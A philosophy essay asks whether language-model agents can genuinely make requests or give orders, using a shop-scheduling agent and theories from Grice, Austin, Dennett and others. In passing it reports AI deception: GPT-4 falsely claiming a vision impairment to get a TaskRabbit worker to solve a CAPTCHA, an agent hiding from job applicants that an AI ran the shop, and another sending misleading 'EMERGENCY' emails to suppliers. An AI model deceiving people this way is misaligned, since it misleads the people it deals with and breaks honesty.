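Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* discusses a version of this argument that concerns linguistic competence in general, and calls it the "Communicative Intention Argument". The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the shop agent's "Please open the shop at nine tomorrow" is a real request has to reject one of the premises. Whether models have such intentions depends on what goes on inside them, but that has no bearing on whether directives such as requests, orders and pleas require such intentions.

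Leighton distinguishes communicative intentions from everyday plans, such as intending to finish a paper tonight, and from what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. A model might lack communicative intentions and still produce messages about shops and opening hours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, defend the stronger conclusion that a model's messages mean nothing.

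Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives a reason to resist that conclusion. In Austin's terms, someone performs a phatic act when they utter words as words of a certain language, in keeping with its grammar. Someone can do this with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it is about a barking dog, and the words keep their usual meaning. Green thinks language models are sensitive enough to grammar to do the same. But if dust happens to settle on a countertop in the shape of that sentence, grammar plays no part in producing it, and Green concludes that there are no words on the countertop. By this standard, the random keystrokes from the coat pocket are not even words, while the agent's message consists of English words with their ordinary meaning. That isn't enough to make it a request, since an actor on stage also utters real words.

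### Grice's analysis, clause by clause

The notion of a communicative intention goes back to Grice (1957), in *Meaning*. Grice wanted to explain how a person means something by a remark, as opposed to the way spots mean measles. Applied to a request, his analysis has three clauses. When the manager texts the worker, he intends

- that she open the shop at nine,
- that she recognise that he intends this, and
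- that her recognising it be part of her reason for opening.

Grice argued for these clauses with cases in which they aren't all met. He imagines getting a very greedy man to leave his room by throwing a pound note out of the window. He intends the man to go, but he hasn't asked him to, because the plan works whether or not the man sees what it is for. If Grice had pointed to the door, he would have been relying on the man to recognise what he wanted. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving at it, but he tells the driver to stop only when he waves.

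It is less obvious why the recognition has to be part of the hearer's reason. Suppose the manager locks the back door in full view of the staff so that they will use the front. They can see what he wants, and he is happy for them to. But they would use the front door even if they didn't know what he wanted, because the back one is locked. He has openly got them to use the front door without asking them to.

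Grice adds that the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention must be a reason for the response "and not merely a cause". He imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as an attempt to make him blush. Grice doesn't think the grunt means anything, because the man can't control his blushing. This restriction suits requests particularly well, because a request leaves the hearer free to refuse.

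A speaker can have an intention without rehearsing it, much as people intend to turn left on the way home without thinking about it. So the manager need not go through elaborate reasoning before he types, even if the analysis can sound as if he must. Grice denied that he was "peopling all our talking life with armies of complicated psychological occurrences."

The manager's message normally satisfies all three clauses, and the random keystrokes satisfy none. The roster program is harder to judge because whoever wrote the template did not have this worker or this Tuesday in mind. But they presumably intended anyone who got the message to turn up at the hour it gave, and to do so because the shop was asking. Grice noticed the same difficulty with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it very unnatural to say that somebody,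 such as the local corporation, meant this by it. He still thought the change involved some sort of reference to somebody's intentions.

Perhaps no person had the three intentions behind the agent's message. The owner wanted the shop to run well, but did not intend that this worker open at nine, and may not know the message exists. Unless the agent had the three intentions, nobody did. On Grice's analysis, the message is therefore a request only if language models have communicative intentions, so the argument depends on its second premise.

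### People who ask without all three intentions

Small children are a problem for the analysis. Leighton describes a two-year-old who says "want" while pointing at a cookie. She communicates well, but it is hard to believe she intends her father to recognise her intention, let alone to give her the cookie partly because he recognises it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, describe a similar toddler who says "book!" to get someone to read to her. They note that adults, too, often get by in conversation with cruder methods than reasoning about each other's minds.

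A parent can refuse to give a toddler a cookie, explain why, and tell the child to ask nicely next time. This would be strange if the child had not asked at all, so it counts against a follower of Grice who replies that toddlers don't make requests in the full sense.

The boss in Kissine's story, who orders a letter typed but expects the secretary to ignore her, raises the opposite problem. She has sophisticated intentions, but she may not intend the secretary to comply, which is the first thing Grice's analysis requires. The analysis could instead require only that the speaker intend the hearer to believe that the speaker wants the thing done. This would cover the boss, but it would make the toddler's case harder, because the toddler would have to intend to affect somebody's beliefs.

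Both speakers still have an aim in addressing someone. The toddler is trying to get the cookie from her father, and the boss means the secretary to take her words as an order. Their cases count against Grice's exact combination of intentions, but they don't support the idea that something with no aims at all could issue a directive.

Another of Leighton's examples might seem to support it. Somebody scribbles "It's raining" on paper, with no intention of telling anyone anything, and a passer-by reads it and takes an umbrella. Leighton concludes that a theory of language does not have to start from the speaker. The example works less well for directives. A note about rain is useful if it is true, whatever the writer intended. Suppose the manager doodles "open at nine" on a pad while on the phone to a friend who runs another shop. If the worker finds the pad and comes in at nine, she has made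 an understandable mistake, because nobody asked her to come.

### The right words in the right setting

Austin's view of speech acts as conventional procedures gives the speaker's intentions a smaller role. For some acts, this view is plainly correct. In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) mention the "triple talaq" of Sunni Muslim practice, in which a man ends his marriage by saying "talaq" to his wife three times, whatever he intends.

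P. F. Strawson replied in 1964 that Austin had generalised too far. Divorces and christenings depend on conventions beyond those that give words their meaning, but many other acts do not, and Strawson explained these by Grice's intentions. Harris and McKinney report a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that supports Strawson. Two hunters stand on opposite banks of a river. Their tribes have never met and they share no language. Each has accidentally thrown his weapon to the other's side. Scanlon argues they could still promise to return each other's weapons. If so, they could surely also ask for their own, because each would first have to get across that he wants his weapon back.

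This shows that people can make requests without a convention, but not that a convention is never enough. A single kind of directive that a convention can bring about by itself would refute the claim that every directive requires a communicative intention.

Assigning a shift plausibly needs no intention behind it. Suppose a shop has the rule that whoever's name appears on the screen at six in the evening opens the next morning. When the agent puts up an employee's name, she has been assigned the shift, much as a batsman is out when the umpire raises a finger. It would be odd for her to object that the agent did not intend her to recognise its intention. Green and Michel concede that nearly anything can be deputised to perform acts of this sort.

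However, such a rule works only for some speech acts. Green and Michel point out that warnings are not conventional in this way, and pleas do not seem to be either. A shop rule could not turn "Please, I have nobody else" into a genuine appeal to the worker's sympathy.

It is also somewhat doubtful that a model takes part in conventions at all. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, observes that chatbots neither follow linguistic conventions nor speak with communicative intentions. Following a convention presumably takes more than producing output that fits it. The shop's rule avoids this objection because the staff and the owner are the ones following the convention. They treat what appears on the screen as settling who works, and the agent only has to make a name appear. But that also makes it less clear that the agent has given an order rather than triggered a rule that other people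 made.

### What the utterance is for

Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Philosophers call this an etiological function, meaning one that a thing has because of its causal history. Ruth Millikan and others have used such functions to explain language. On their approach, an utterance is a directive if utterances of its kind persist because they get hearers to act. For example, people keep saying "please open the window" because windows often get opened as a result. This condition doesn't involve the speaker's mind, so if the theory is true, a directive does not need a communicative intention.

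Whether a model issues directives then depends on why it produces sentences like "Please open the shop at nine tomorrow." Training on text prediction makes such a sentence more likely because similar sentences occur in similar places in the training text, regardless of whether anyone complies. Williams and Bayne report that Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn therefore hold that the outputs of a model trained only on prediction might have only the function of being statistically probable.

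Descent from human requests does not seem to be enough to make a model's sentence a request. A photocopy of an old note saying "please open at nine" also descends from a request, but a worker who finds it in the copier's tray has not been asked again to do anything. This example counts against the objection that the model inherits a function from the people it imitates, whose requests have survived in English because people comply with them.

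Fine-tuning on human ratings comes closer to what the function theory requires. Suppose a user reports that a program has crashed, and the model answers, "Could you send me the error message?" Raters may well prefer this to a guess, so the model becomes more likely to ask. But they prefer it because it is what a good assistant would write, and the training works just as well if nobody ever sends the error message. The model therefore keeps producing the sentence because third parties approve of it, whereas the function theory requires that it do so because hearers act on it.

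Training a model on tasks it can complete only through other people would give its messages the right history. If developers rewarded an agent whenever a shop opened on time, and this led it to send more of the messages that get staff out of bed, those messages would exist because hearers acted on them, just as human requests do. The case would be less clear if the developers used another program to play the staff, because the messages would have persisted through their effect on software rather than people.

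A single success is not enough. Millière and Buckner recount a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The exchange looks like a dishonest request. But the developers had already trained the model, so the worker's response could not have given it its tendency to write such messages.

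A system can also acquire a function through use after training. Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots continue to exist partly because their answers are informative often enough. Similarly, an owner might keep an agent in charge because the staff comply with its messages. The roster program qualifies even more easily, since a shop would soon stop sending the nightly message if its staff ignored it.

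An awkward consequence of the theory is that two agents could have exactly the same parameters and send exactly the same message, yet only one would be making a request, because of how developers trained it or why an owner kept it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) notes that appeals to such histories are influential in a related debate about whether activity inside a model represents things like grapefruits and governments or only words. The paper looks for an alternative to them.

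In the thesis *Not Function but Function Conquered*, Hill (2024) argues that the function theory of directives is false, using counterexamples meant to show that it lets in too many kinds of causation. An invented case illustrates the problem. A supermarket's software plays thousands of murmured phrases over the speakers and keeps the ones after which customers stay longest. It ends up playing "stay a while", too quietly for anyone to hear consciously. The phrase persists because it causes hearers to act in response to it, so the theory classes it as a directive. But nobody has asked the customers to stay, and they had no chance to refuse.

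A defender of the theory would naturally reply that the hearer must respond by understanding the words. Hill thinks this is the right kind of repair, but that it gives up much of what made the theory distinctive. The most plausible version would require specific internal processes to cause both the directive and the hearer's response. That would make the theory more like the ones it was supposed to replace, which explain directives by beliefs, desires and intentions. Grice had reached a similar position with his example of the blushing man. But the internal process in the speaker could be much simpler than Grice's three intentions, and it is an open question whether a language model has such a process.

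### Proposing a commitment

Linhares (2025), in *Directives and intentions*, explains directives by their effect on a conversation. On this account, a directive is a proposal that its addressee publicly commit to an action. If a manager gives a worker a directive and she answers "OK", she has taken on the commitment, and the manager can plan around it.

Linhares uses the account to explain why "Open at nine" clashes with "Stay at home until ten". A person cannot coherently intend to do both. The account also explains how a directive can answer a question. If the worker asks "What am I to do tomorrow?", "Open the shop at nine" is a complete reply, because she was asking what to commit to. Linhares offers a related explanation of why imperatives seldom go together with statements such as "you should open the shop" or "I want you to open the shop". Such statements can also serve as directives,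 but only indirectly.

The intentions in this account are mainly the hearer's. This seems to help the case for the agent, because the worker has to commit herself, and she has a mind. Something without a mind can apparently present her with a commitment too. For example, a calendar program can display "Tuesday, 9:00, open shop" above the buttons "accept" and "decline", and if she presses "accept", her colleagues can hold her to it.

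Whether the program has *proposed* anything is a separate question, since proposing also looks like a speech act. Harris and McKinney explain why theories of this kind tend to leave that question open. Many philosophers, following David Lewis, compare a conversation to a baseball game with a scoreboard. The scoreboard records what the participants take for granted, which questions they are trying to answer, and what is on each person's to-do list. A directive is then a proposal to change a to-do list. Followers of Grice can accept this by adding that the scoreboard consists of the participants' shared states of mind, and that a speaker proposes a change by intending to bring it about. Others hold that conventions and the history of the conversation determine the score, even when the speaker intended something else. Linhares's definition is compatible with both views, so it doesn't settle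 whether directives require communicative intentions.

The linguist Bart Geurts takes a firmer view: performing a speech act means undertaking social commitments, not having communicative intentions. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, contrasts this view with the intention theory. But removing the need for intentions may not make it any easier for machines to perform speech acts. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that orders, promises and assertions always create commitments and entitlements between particular parties. When a chatbot produces the words of an order, it is unclear who has taken on the speaker's commitments and entitlements.

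### Speakers who have something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make a similar point about stating facts. They argue that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that their job is to get things right. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. Butlin and Viebahn think models trained only on prediction do not meet the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may meet it, but nobody can sanction them.

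As Williams and Bayne explain, a speaker is open to sanctions in Butlin and Viebahn's sense only if other people keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the need for the last condition with a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when the reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy and it responds to them, but it would be implausible to say that it asserts anything or that they are punishing it, because a bad reputation isn't bad for the thermometer. Fine-tuning makes a chatbot responsive to people's judgements in a somewhat similar way. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests, and they see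 little reason to think that the chatbots they discuss are conscious or care about anything.

The argument does not involve communicative intentions. If it also works for directives, a model could fail to issue them even if directives do not require communicative intentions.

The function of getting hearers to act is an obvious counterpart to descriptive functions, but sanctions are harder to transfer to requests. People do keep track of how someone uses requests. The Stockholm café's suppliers got several emails headed "EMERGENCY" about mistaken orders, so they had good reason to hurry less the next time. A human manager who loses his suppliers' goodwill this way loses something that matters to him. The café's agent may get worse service, and its developers may retrain it, but this could matter as little to the agent as recalibration does to the thermometer.

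Requests fit the requirement fairly well, because someone who asks a favour owes something in return and can be blamed for never repaying it. Orders fit it less well, because giving an order mostly exposes the hearer to criticism, whereas asserting a falsehood exposes the speaker. A worker who ignores an order to open the shop, for example, gets a warning. A manager can be disciplined for abusing his position, but that possibility does not seem to be what makes his words an order, since an absolute monarch whom nobody dares to sanction can still give orders.

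Toddlers are a difficulty here too, because Williams and Bayne say that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense, and yet "book!" looks like a way of asking for a book. They conclude that speech acts have borderline cases. They think chatbots are "proto-asserters", with some of the features of asserters and only part of others, much as a child who takes a few hesitant steps is neither clearly a walker nor clearly a non-walker. Green and Michel doubt that something can partly be a speech act, just as a person can't partly place a bet. The graded view seems right about children, but it is less helpful to the worker, who has to decide whether she owes anyone a reply.

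### An emailed order that may come from a machine

Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, asks whether someone who gets an order by email has been ordered to do anything, now that a language model might have written the email. Cousens considers two responses. People could treat an email as an order only if they know that a human wrote it. This would preserve the standard theories, but people often can't know who wrote an email, so they would lose much of their ability to order, promise and offer things online. Or they could treat the outputs of language models as full speech acts, which means giving up the idea that speech acts require intentions. Cousens adds that humans might then be able to perform speech acts unintentionally as well.

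The worry about not knowing is realistic, since people in the die-rolling experiment who guessed whether a human or GPT-J had written their advice did no better than chance. But this does not show that the standard theories are wrong. Bianchi (2013), in *How to do things with (recorded) words*, distinguishes the context that makes a written or recorded utterance the act it is from the information a reader uses to identify that act. Cousens's case concerns the reader's information. If the manager wrote the email, he has given an order even if the worker suspects a machine. People faced the same problem with forged letters for centuries and still accepted that genuine letters could give orders. They learned to check the seal, just as the worker can phone the manager to check the email.

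Checking takes effort, and the effort grows with the number of machine-written messages. Cousens is right that this makes the intention theory harder to apply in practice, but even great difficulty in applying a theory is not evidence that it is false.

Cousens points out that we can't easily avoid intentions by saying that a message is an order if the hearer takes it as one, because philosophers usually explain this uptake as recognising the speaker's intention. If the agent has no intention, the worker can only imagine one, not recognise it.

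On a bolder theory, treating a message as an order makes it one, and recognition isn't required. The random keystrokes would then become an order as soon as the worker set her alarm, and the manager's real message would never have been an order if the worker had deleted it as spam. She could never disobey an order by refusing to see it as one. Kukla's claim about uptake is more modest, because it starts from a woman who is entitled to give an order, which her hearers turn into a weaker speech act. That is more plausible than hearers creating a speech act out of nothing.

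Cousens proposes basing the force of an utterance on its contribution to the conversational scoreboard, instead of on the speaker's intention or the hearer's uptake. This can handle the keystrokes if rules determine the score, as they do in baseball, where a ball blown over the fence by the wind is not a home run even if the whole crowd cheers. The agent's messages might be genuine moves if the shop's staff and owner have an established practice of treating them that way. The proposal therefore depends on the version of the scoreboard on which conventions and history can overrule the speaker's intention, and followers of Grice reject that version.

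Some researchers already talk the way Cousens recommends. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) classify the outputs of language models as illocutionary acts, including directives, to measure how these outputs harm social groups. They can do this by looking at the text and its apparent purpose. That is probably good enough for measuring harm, since an insulting command can do damage whether or not anything intended it.

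### Objectives in place of intentions

Green and Michel try to allow for machine speakers while still taking the speaker's aims into account. Following the philosopher David Armstrong, they replace Grice's intentions with objectives. A person can have the objective of doing something with little confidence that they can do it, whereas intending to do it seems to require more confidence. They also think that some intentions are tied to consciousness and that objectives need not be.

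An objective is more than a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner has goals, they say, because it keeps adjusting its behaviour until it reaches a certain state. But to have beliefs and objectives, a system needs representations that meet the following conditions.

| | Belief | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A statement, such as "The marble is in the bowl" | A statement or command, such as "Put the marble in the bowl" |
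| Use | The system treats it as matching how the world is | The system treats it as matching how the world is to be changed |
| Concepts | The system is complex and perceptive enough to tell marbles from dice | The same |
| Inference | The system can infer that the marble is not in the cup | It can draw comparable inferences |

According to Green and Michel, we are justified in attributing beliefs and objectives to a machine if they are an essential part of a best explanation of what it does. They compare two imaginary machines that enforce speed limits in a German district. Traffic I is connected to roadside cameras and posts a letter demanding 50 euros from anyone who drives too fast. We can explain its behaviour without attributing beliefs or objectives to it. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, monitors the weather and the traffic, and works with other robots to stop speeding drivers.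 It asks drivers why they were speeding and, depending on their answers, fines them 20 euros or just warns them. Green and Michel think we explain RobotCop's behaviour best by saying what it believes and what it is trying to achieve.

They also drop the requirement that the speaker aim to have this objective recognised, at least for someone who speaks on behalf of another. Their example is a clerk who writes to a taxpayer for the state of Missouri. The taxpayer owed $1,432 but paid $1,234, so the clerk asks for the remaining $198 and warns of a surcharge. He has some objective in writing the letter, but it is doubtful that he has any intentions about how the taxpayer will recognise it. He still makes a request and gives a warning, because the state has authorised him to write and he keeps within what the state is committed to. Grice required the intention to be recognised partly to exclude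 cases like the pound note, in which a person gets his way without saying anything. Green and Michel suggest that in the clerk's case the institution makes the letter's purpose open, which partly replaces the intention Grice required of the speaker.

The formal version of Green and Michel's argument has a gap. They start from the premise that some machines convey information in words on somebody's behalf, within the limits of that party's commitments, and they support this with Traffic I. Their second step is that whenever a machine does this, it performs speech acts by producing sentences with communicative objectives. But by their own account Traffic I has no objectives, so it is a counterexample to the second step. They could avoid this by restricting the argument to machines like RobotCop. The argument would then show only that machines with objectives can perform speech acts on somebody's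 behalf, but that is enough for their conclusion that such machines are possible.

If they are right, Grice's three intentions are not necessary for every directive, and the argument that language models cannot issue directives fails as it stands. Its defenders could replace the first premise with the weaker claim that a directive requires an objective concerning the hearer. This version fits the toddler, who wants her father to hand over the cookie, and it explains why the keystrokes and the murmured phrase in the supermarket are not requests. It also fits the insincere boss if her objective can be for the secretary to believe he is under orders. The shift on the screen remains an exception if assigning a shift by rule counts as giving an order.

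The weaker premise makes the rest of the argument harder to defend, because one would have to show that language models have no objectives at all, not just that they lack Grice's elaborate intentions. The roster program resembles Traffic I, since a table lookup explains everything it does. The shop agent looks more like RobotCop. It reads the roster, works out who is free, writes to that person, and may write to someone else if she refuses.

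## Do language models have intentions?

Someone who says language models have no communicative intentions may mean that a model has no aims at all, or only that it never aims to affect a hearer's mind.

### Goals, plans and other people's minds

A thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, because it switches the heating on and off to keep the room at a set temperature. A chess computer has something like a plan when it gives up a knight to win a queen three moves later. Both can do this without taking account of what anybody thinks.

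Luna, the agent at Andon Market, did not say in its job advertisements that an AI ran the shop, because that might put off good candidates. If Luna intended anything by this, it intended to affect what applicants thought. But it did not have a communicative intention, because the omission works best if applicants don't notice it. The manager who texts "Please open the shop at nine tomorrow", by contrast, wants the worker to recognize what he wants.

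Followers of Grice think a request requires this last, demanding kind of intention. Green and Michel would require only an objective, such as getting this worker to open the shop. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models cannot plausibly have even the intentions needed to give words their literal meaning.

### Goals that come from outside

One argument against models having intentions goes back to Immanuel Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watch is a mechanism. Its maker chose its purpose and arranged its parts to serve it, and it makes no difference to the watch whether it shows the right time. An organism, even a bacterium, maintains and repairs itself, and it dies when it stops. On this view, only something with its own goals can intend anything, so a model, which gets its goals from developers and users, has no intentions and performs no speech acts.

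Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar conclusion from theories that tie the mind to a living body. They argue that an autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. In their view, language models fail the first two requirements and partly fail the third. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own.

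If a system has goals of its own, it should make sense to ask whether it went wrong by accident or on purpose. A manager who sends a worker to the wrong address may have mistyped it or may want her to be late, whereas a slow watch can only be malfunctioning. Many chatbot errors are like the watch's. But GPT-4's false claim to have a vision impairment, in the test with the freelance worker, suited the task too well to look like a malfunction.

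A Kantian can reply that the task still came from the people running the test. That is true, but it is doubtful that it matters for requests. The manager also got the goal of opening at nine from someone else, the shop's owner, and may not care about it for its own sake, yet he still asks the worker to come. The Kantian could add that the manager took on the owner's goal to serve goals of his own, such as earning a living. That may well bear on whether he deserves blame or wages, but the Kantian would need a further argument to show that making a request requires having goals of one's own.

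### Praying for rain

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, leaves open whether models have goals or intentions in general. The argument, published in 2026, is that they cannot have intentions about mental states:

1. Language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.
2. A theory of mind, which lets people explain and predict behaviour by mental states, is a theory about causes. It includes claims such as "fear causes flight".
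3. So language models have no theory of mind, and cannot form intentions about what anyone believes or wants.
4. Speech acts require such intentions.
5. So language models perform no speech acts.

The support for the first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen explains it with church records from Murcia in Spain, which run from 1600 to 1836. In the month after the local church prayed for rain, the chance of rain on any one day was 71% higher than at other times. The economists who studied the records think that droughts explain this, because a long dry spell makes people pray and also tends to come before rain. If they are right, then in Pearl's notation:

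P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

"Do(prayer)" means that someone intervenes to make the prayer happen instead of just observing it. The records by themselves fit both the economists' explanation and the hypothesis that prayer brings rain. Pearl holds that no system can work out causes from such data unless it starts with some causal assumptions. Tiehen argues that language models start with none and learn only which words tend to follow which.

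Suppose a church uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests, and the chatbot writes "Please God, make it rain" whenever somebody mentions a drought. According to Tiehen, the chatbot is not praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand its words and act on them. The shop agent would be in the same position when it writes to the worker.

Unlike a table of prayers and rainfall, the text that models learn from contains people's statements about what causes what, including the economists' explanation of the rain in Murcia. Tiehen could reply that a reader must already understand causation to learn from such statements. But models also learn from the results of what they do. When developers reward a model for writing code that runs, the test result depends on the code the model writes. Writing that code is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and so is sending a worker a message and getting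 an answer. Tiehen points out that even a body would not guarantee causal understanding, and the same is true of tools. Still, an argument about what a system can learn by observation alone does not apply to a system that also acts.

Models do well on tests of theory of mind. Tiehen reports a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions involving six layers of mental states, compared with 82% for human adults. The layers are nested, as in what I know that you believe that I want. Tiehen attributes the model's success to the fact that words for mental states are observable, unlike the states themselves. A model trained on "Joanna is crying because she is in pain" can associate "crying" with "pain" without supposing that her crying has an unseen cause.

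Tiehen accepts that some behaviour would count against this explanation. Tiehen expects a system with a theory of mind to use it all the time, by lying, threatening and pleading to get what it wants, and finds the evidence for such behaviour underwhelming. That assessment fits early chatbots better than agents. Luna withheld a fact because of how applicants would react to it. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed them to change an order. Tiehen could reply that both agents were only reproducing patterns in how managers write, but if that explains every lie and every plea, such behaviour could never count as evidence of a theory of mind.

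### Deep and shallow theories of desire

Whether Mona wanted the orders changed also depends on what wanting is. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, distinguishes deep theories of belief and desire from shallow ones. On a deep theory, a desire is a state inside the brain or processor that represents a state of affairs and helps cause action. On a shallow theory, it is a disposition of the whole system, like conscientiousness. Wanting the shop open at nine then means being disposed, in a wide range of situations, to do what would help get it open. Some internal mechanism must produce the disposition, but the theory does not specify what kind.

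Deep theories require evidence about a model's internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet key conditions of each of several theories of what makes an internal state represent something. They treat dispositions to act as a separate matter. This is sensible because a model could represent a shop's opening hours without being disposed to get anyone to open the shop.

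The best-known shallow theory is Daniel Dennett's, which describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as it was designed or evolved to. From the intentional stance, one works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that the system really has them if the intentional stance yields a lot of predictive power that the other stances cannot feasibly supply.

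Dennett adds that we should not attribute richer beliefs and desires than prediction requires. A thermostat can't distinguish rooms from boilers or anything else, so at most it believes that something is too something, not that the room is too cold.

Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking where the novelist Balzac had married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that the bride had been there on the wedding day, and that a woman should go there if she wanted to visit the place where her favourite author, Balzac, had married. One could roughly predict these answers by assuming that the model believed Balzac had married in Berdychiv, but one could hardly predict them from its billions of parameters. On a shallow theory of belief, the model therefore had that belief. In another trial it said Paris, so the belief was not very stable.

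Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest that such attitudes could explain how models sometimes use new names for new things. Suppose the shop agent plans a new delivery route and starts calling it "the Tuesday loop". The agent can't simply be passing on the name's reference from human texts, as a photocopier would, because nobody had used the name for that route. An intention to refer to the route would easily explain the name's reference. They stress that a theory like Dennett's allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and does not require consciousness.

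### The chat game

Frankish adopts a shallow theory partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt, but still concludes that they neither advise nor request anything. Under Dennett's method, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need to communicate because they depend on others to survive. Frankish argues that a language model has no needs it could satisfy by informing or warning anyone. It was trained on text in which people did these things, so its output looks as if it were doing them too.

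This leaves a puzzle, because the intentional stance works well on chatbots, and a system with beliefs but no desires would never do anything. Frankish solves it by comparing the chatbot with a chess computer, which we predict by supposing that it wants to play chess. Similarly, a language model has one basic desire, to play what Frankish calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and must give a reply that is cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules, for example by asking for verse or fiction.

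So when a model writes "You should see a doctor", it is making a move in the game. It believes many things but wants only to play. Frankish calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt." The shop agent's message would also be a move in the game. The worker would be wrong to think that anyone had asked her to come, though she might still have a reason to come.

Frankish grants that people, judged only by what they say, could also be playing the chat game. He says we attribute more desires to them because their words belong to a large web of other behaviour. A man who says he wants coffee also walks to the kitchen and fills the kettle. To predict all of this, we need to suppose that he wants coffee.

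### Agents that do more than talk

An agent's words are also connected to its other behaviour, though there is less of it. A competent agent in the shop checks the roster, writes to a worker, marks her down for the shift if she agrees, and tries somebody else if she refuses. It may also order milk for the morning. We can predict all these steps, including the message to the next worker, by assuming that the agent wants the shop open at nine. If we assume only that it wants to produce cooperative replies, we have to add that, in this game, replying well includes getting the shop open.

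Frankish could accept that addition. He already allows instrumental desires that serve the desire to play, though he has in mind desires to produce particular pieces of text. He could also point out that everything the agent does, including ordering milk, consists of producing text that other software carries out. But human speech and movement likewise consist of sending nerve signals that muscles carry out, and a shallow theory is about the pattern in the behaviour.

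An instrumental desire seems to be enough for a request. A cashier who asks "Could you sign here?" may want the signature only because her job requires it, but she has still asked the customer to sign. An actor who says the same line on stage has not asked anyone for anything. In Frankish's chat game, the model looks like the actor. The agent resembles the cashier in one important way, because what it does next depends on whether it gets what its words call for.

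Frankish's appeal to needs is also open to question. A chess computer does not need to play chess any more than an agent needs a shop to be open, but he attributes to it a desire to play because doing so predicts its moves. By the same standard, an agent could have a desire about the shop without needing anything from it.

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* goes further, claiming that managing a long task and behaving as if one wanted something are more or less the same fact. A system that gets past one obstacle after another keeps turning back towards a target, which is wanting in the essay's behavioural sense. One reply is that a model might only answer the question "What would get the shop open, given these obstacles?" each time somebody asks. If other software carries out the answers, the whole system steers towards an open shop, although the model only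 gives good advice. This distinction matters for whether the network itself has the desire, but it matters less if the agent includes the software, as it does on the usual definition.

Real agents do not always fit the pattern well. Luna, for example, lost track of its own attendance policy for months. If a human manager forgot a policy for that long, we would hesitate to say that he wanted it enforced all that time. So an agent may have fairly clear aims when it fills tomorrow's shift but much less clear ones over a season.

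### A definition that experimenters can test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action was also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway.

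We can apply the definition to the shop using invented numbers. The agent can write to the worker or stay silent. Having the shop open at nine is worth 10 to the agent, and sending a message subtracts 1 because the staff dislike getting messages. Nobody comes without a message, so writing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and silence is worth 0. The message would also wake the worker's flatmate, which makes no difference to the agent. The table shows what silence would be worth if certain outcomes were guaranteed.

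| Guaranteed even if the agent stays silent | Value of silence | At least as good as writing (9)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The flatmate wakes up | 0 | No |
| The worker learns that the agent wants the shop open, and comes as a result | 10 | Yes |
| The shop opens at nine | 10 | Yes |
| The shop opens at nine and the flatmate wakes up | 10 | Yes, but the flatmate is superfluous |

The agent intends the shop to open but does not intend to wake the flatmate. The last row shows why the definition must count a set of outcomes only if no smaller part of it would be enough. Otherwise, any side effect could be added to the set. Ward and colleagues include sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but might keep her money if giving would achieve only one of these.

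Under the definition, an agent that intends an end also intends the means necessary to achieve it. If the agent's message can work only by letting the worker know what the agent wants, then the agent intends her to know it. This is close to the intention Grice required, and the agent can have it without elaborate reasoning beforehand. But Ward and colleagues judge intention by the agent's own picture of what causes what, so the agent intends her to know only if that picture includes her state of mind. Otherwise the agent might intend the door to open and treat the message simply as something that makes it open. Tiehen's argument therefore remains relevant, because it gives a reason to think that a model's picture of the world could not include minds.

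Nobody can simply read a model's picture of the world from its parameters, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. An experimenter arranges for the outcome to happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions are equivalent for an agent that acts optimally however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

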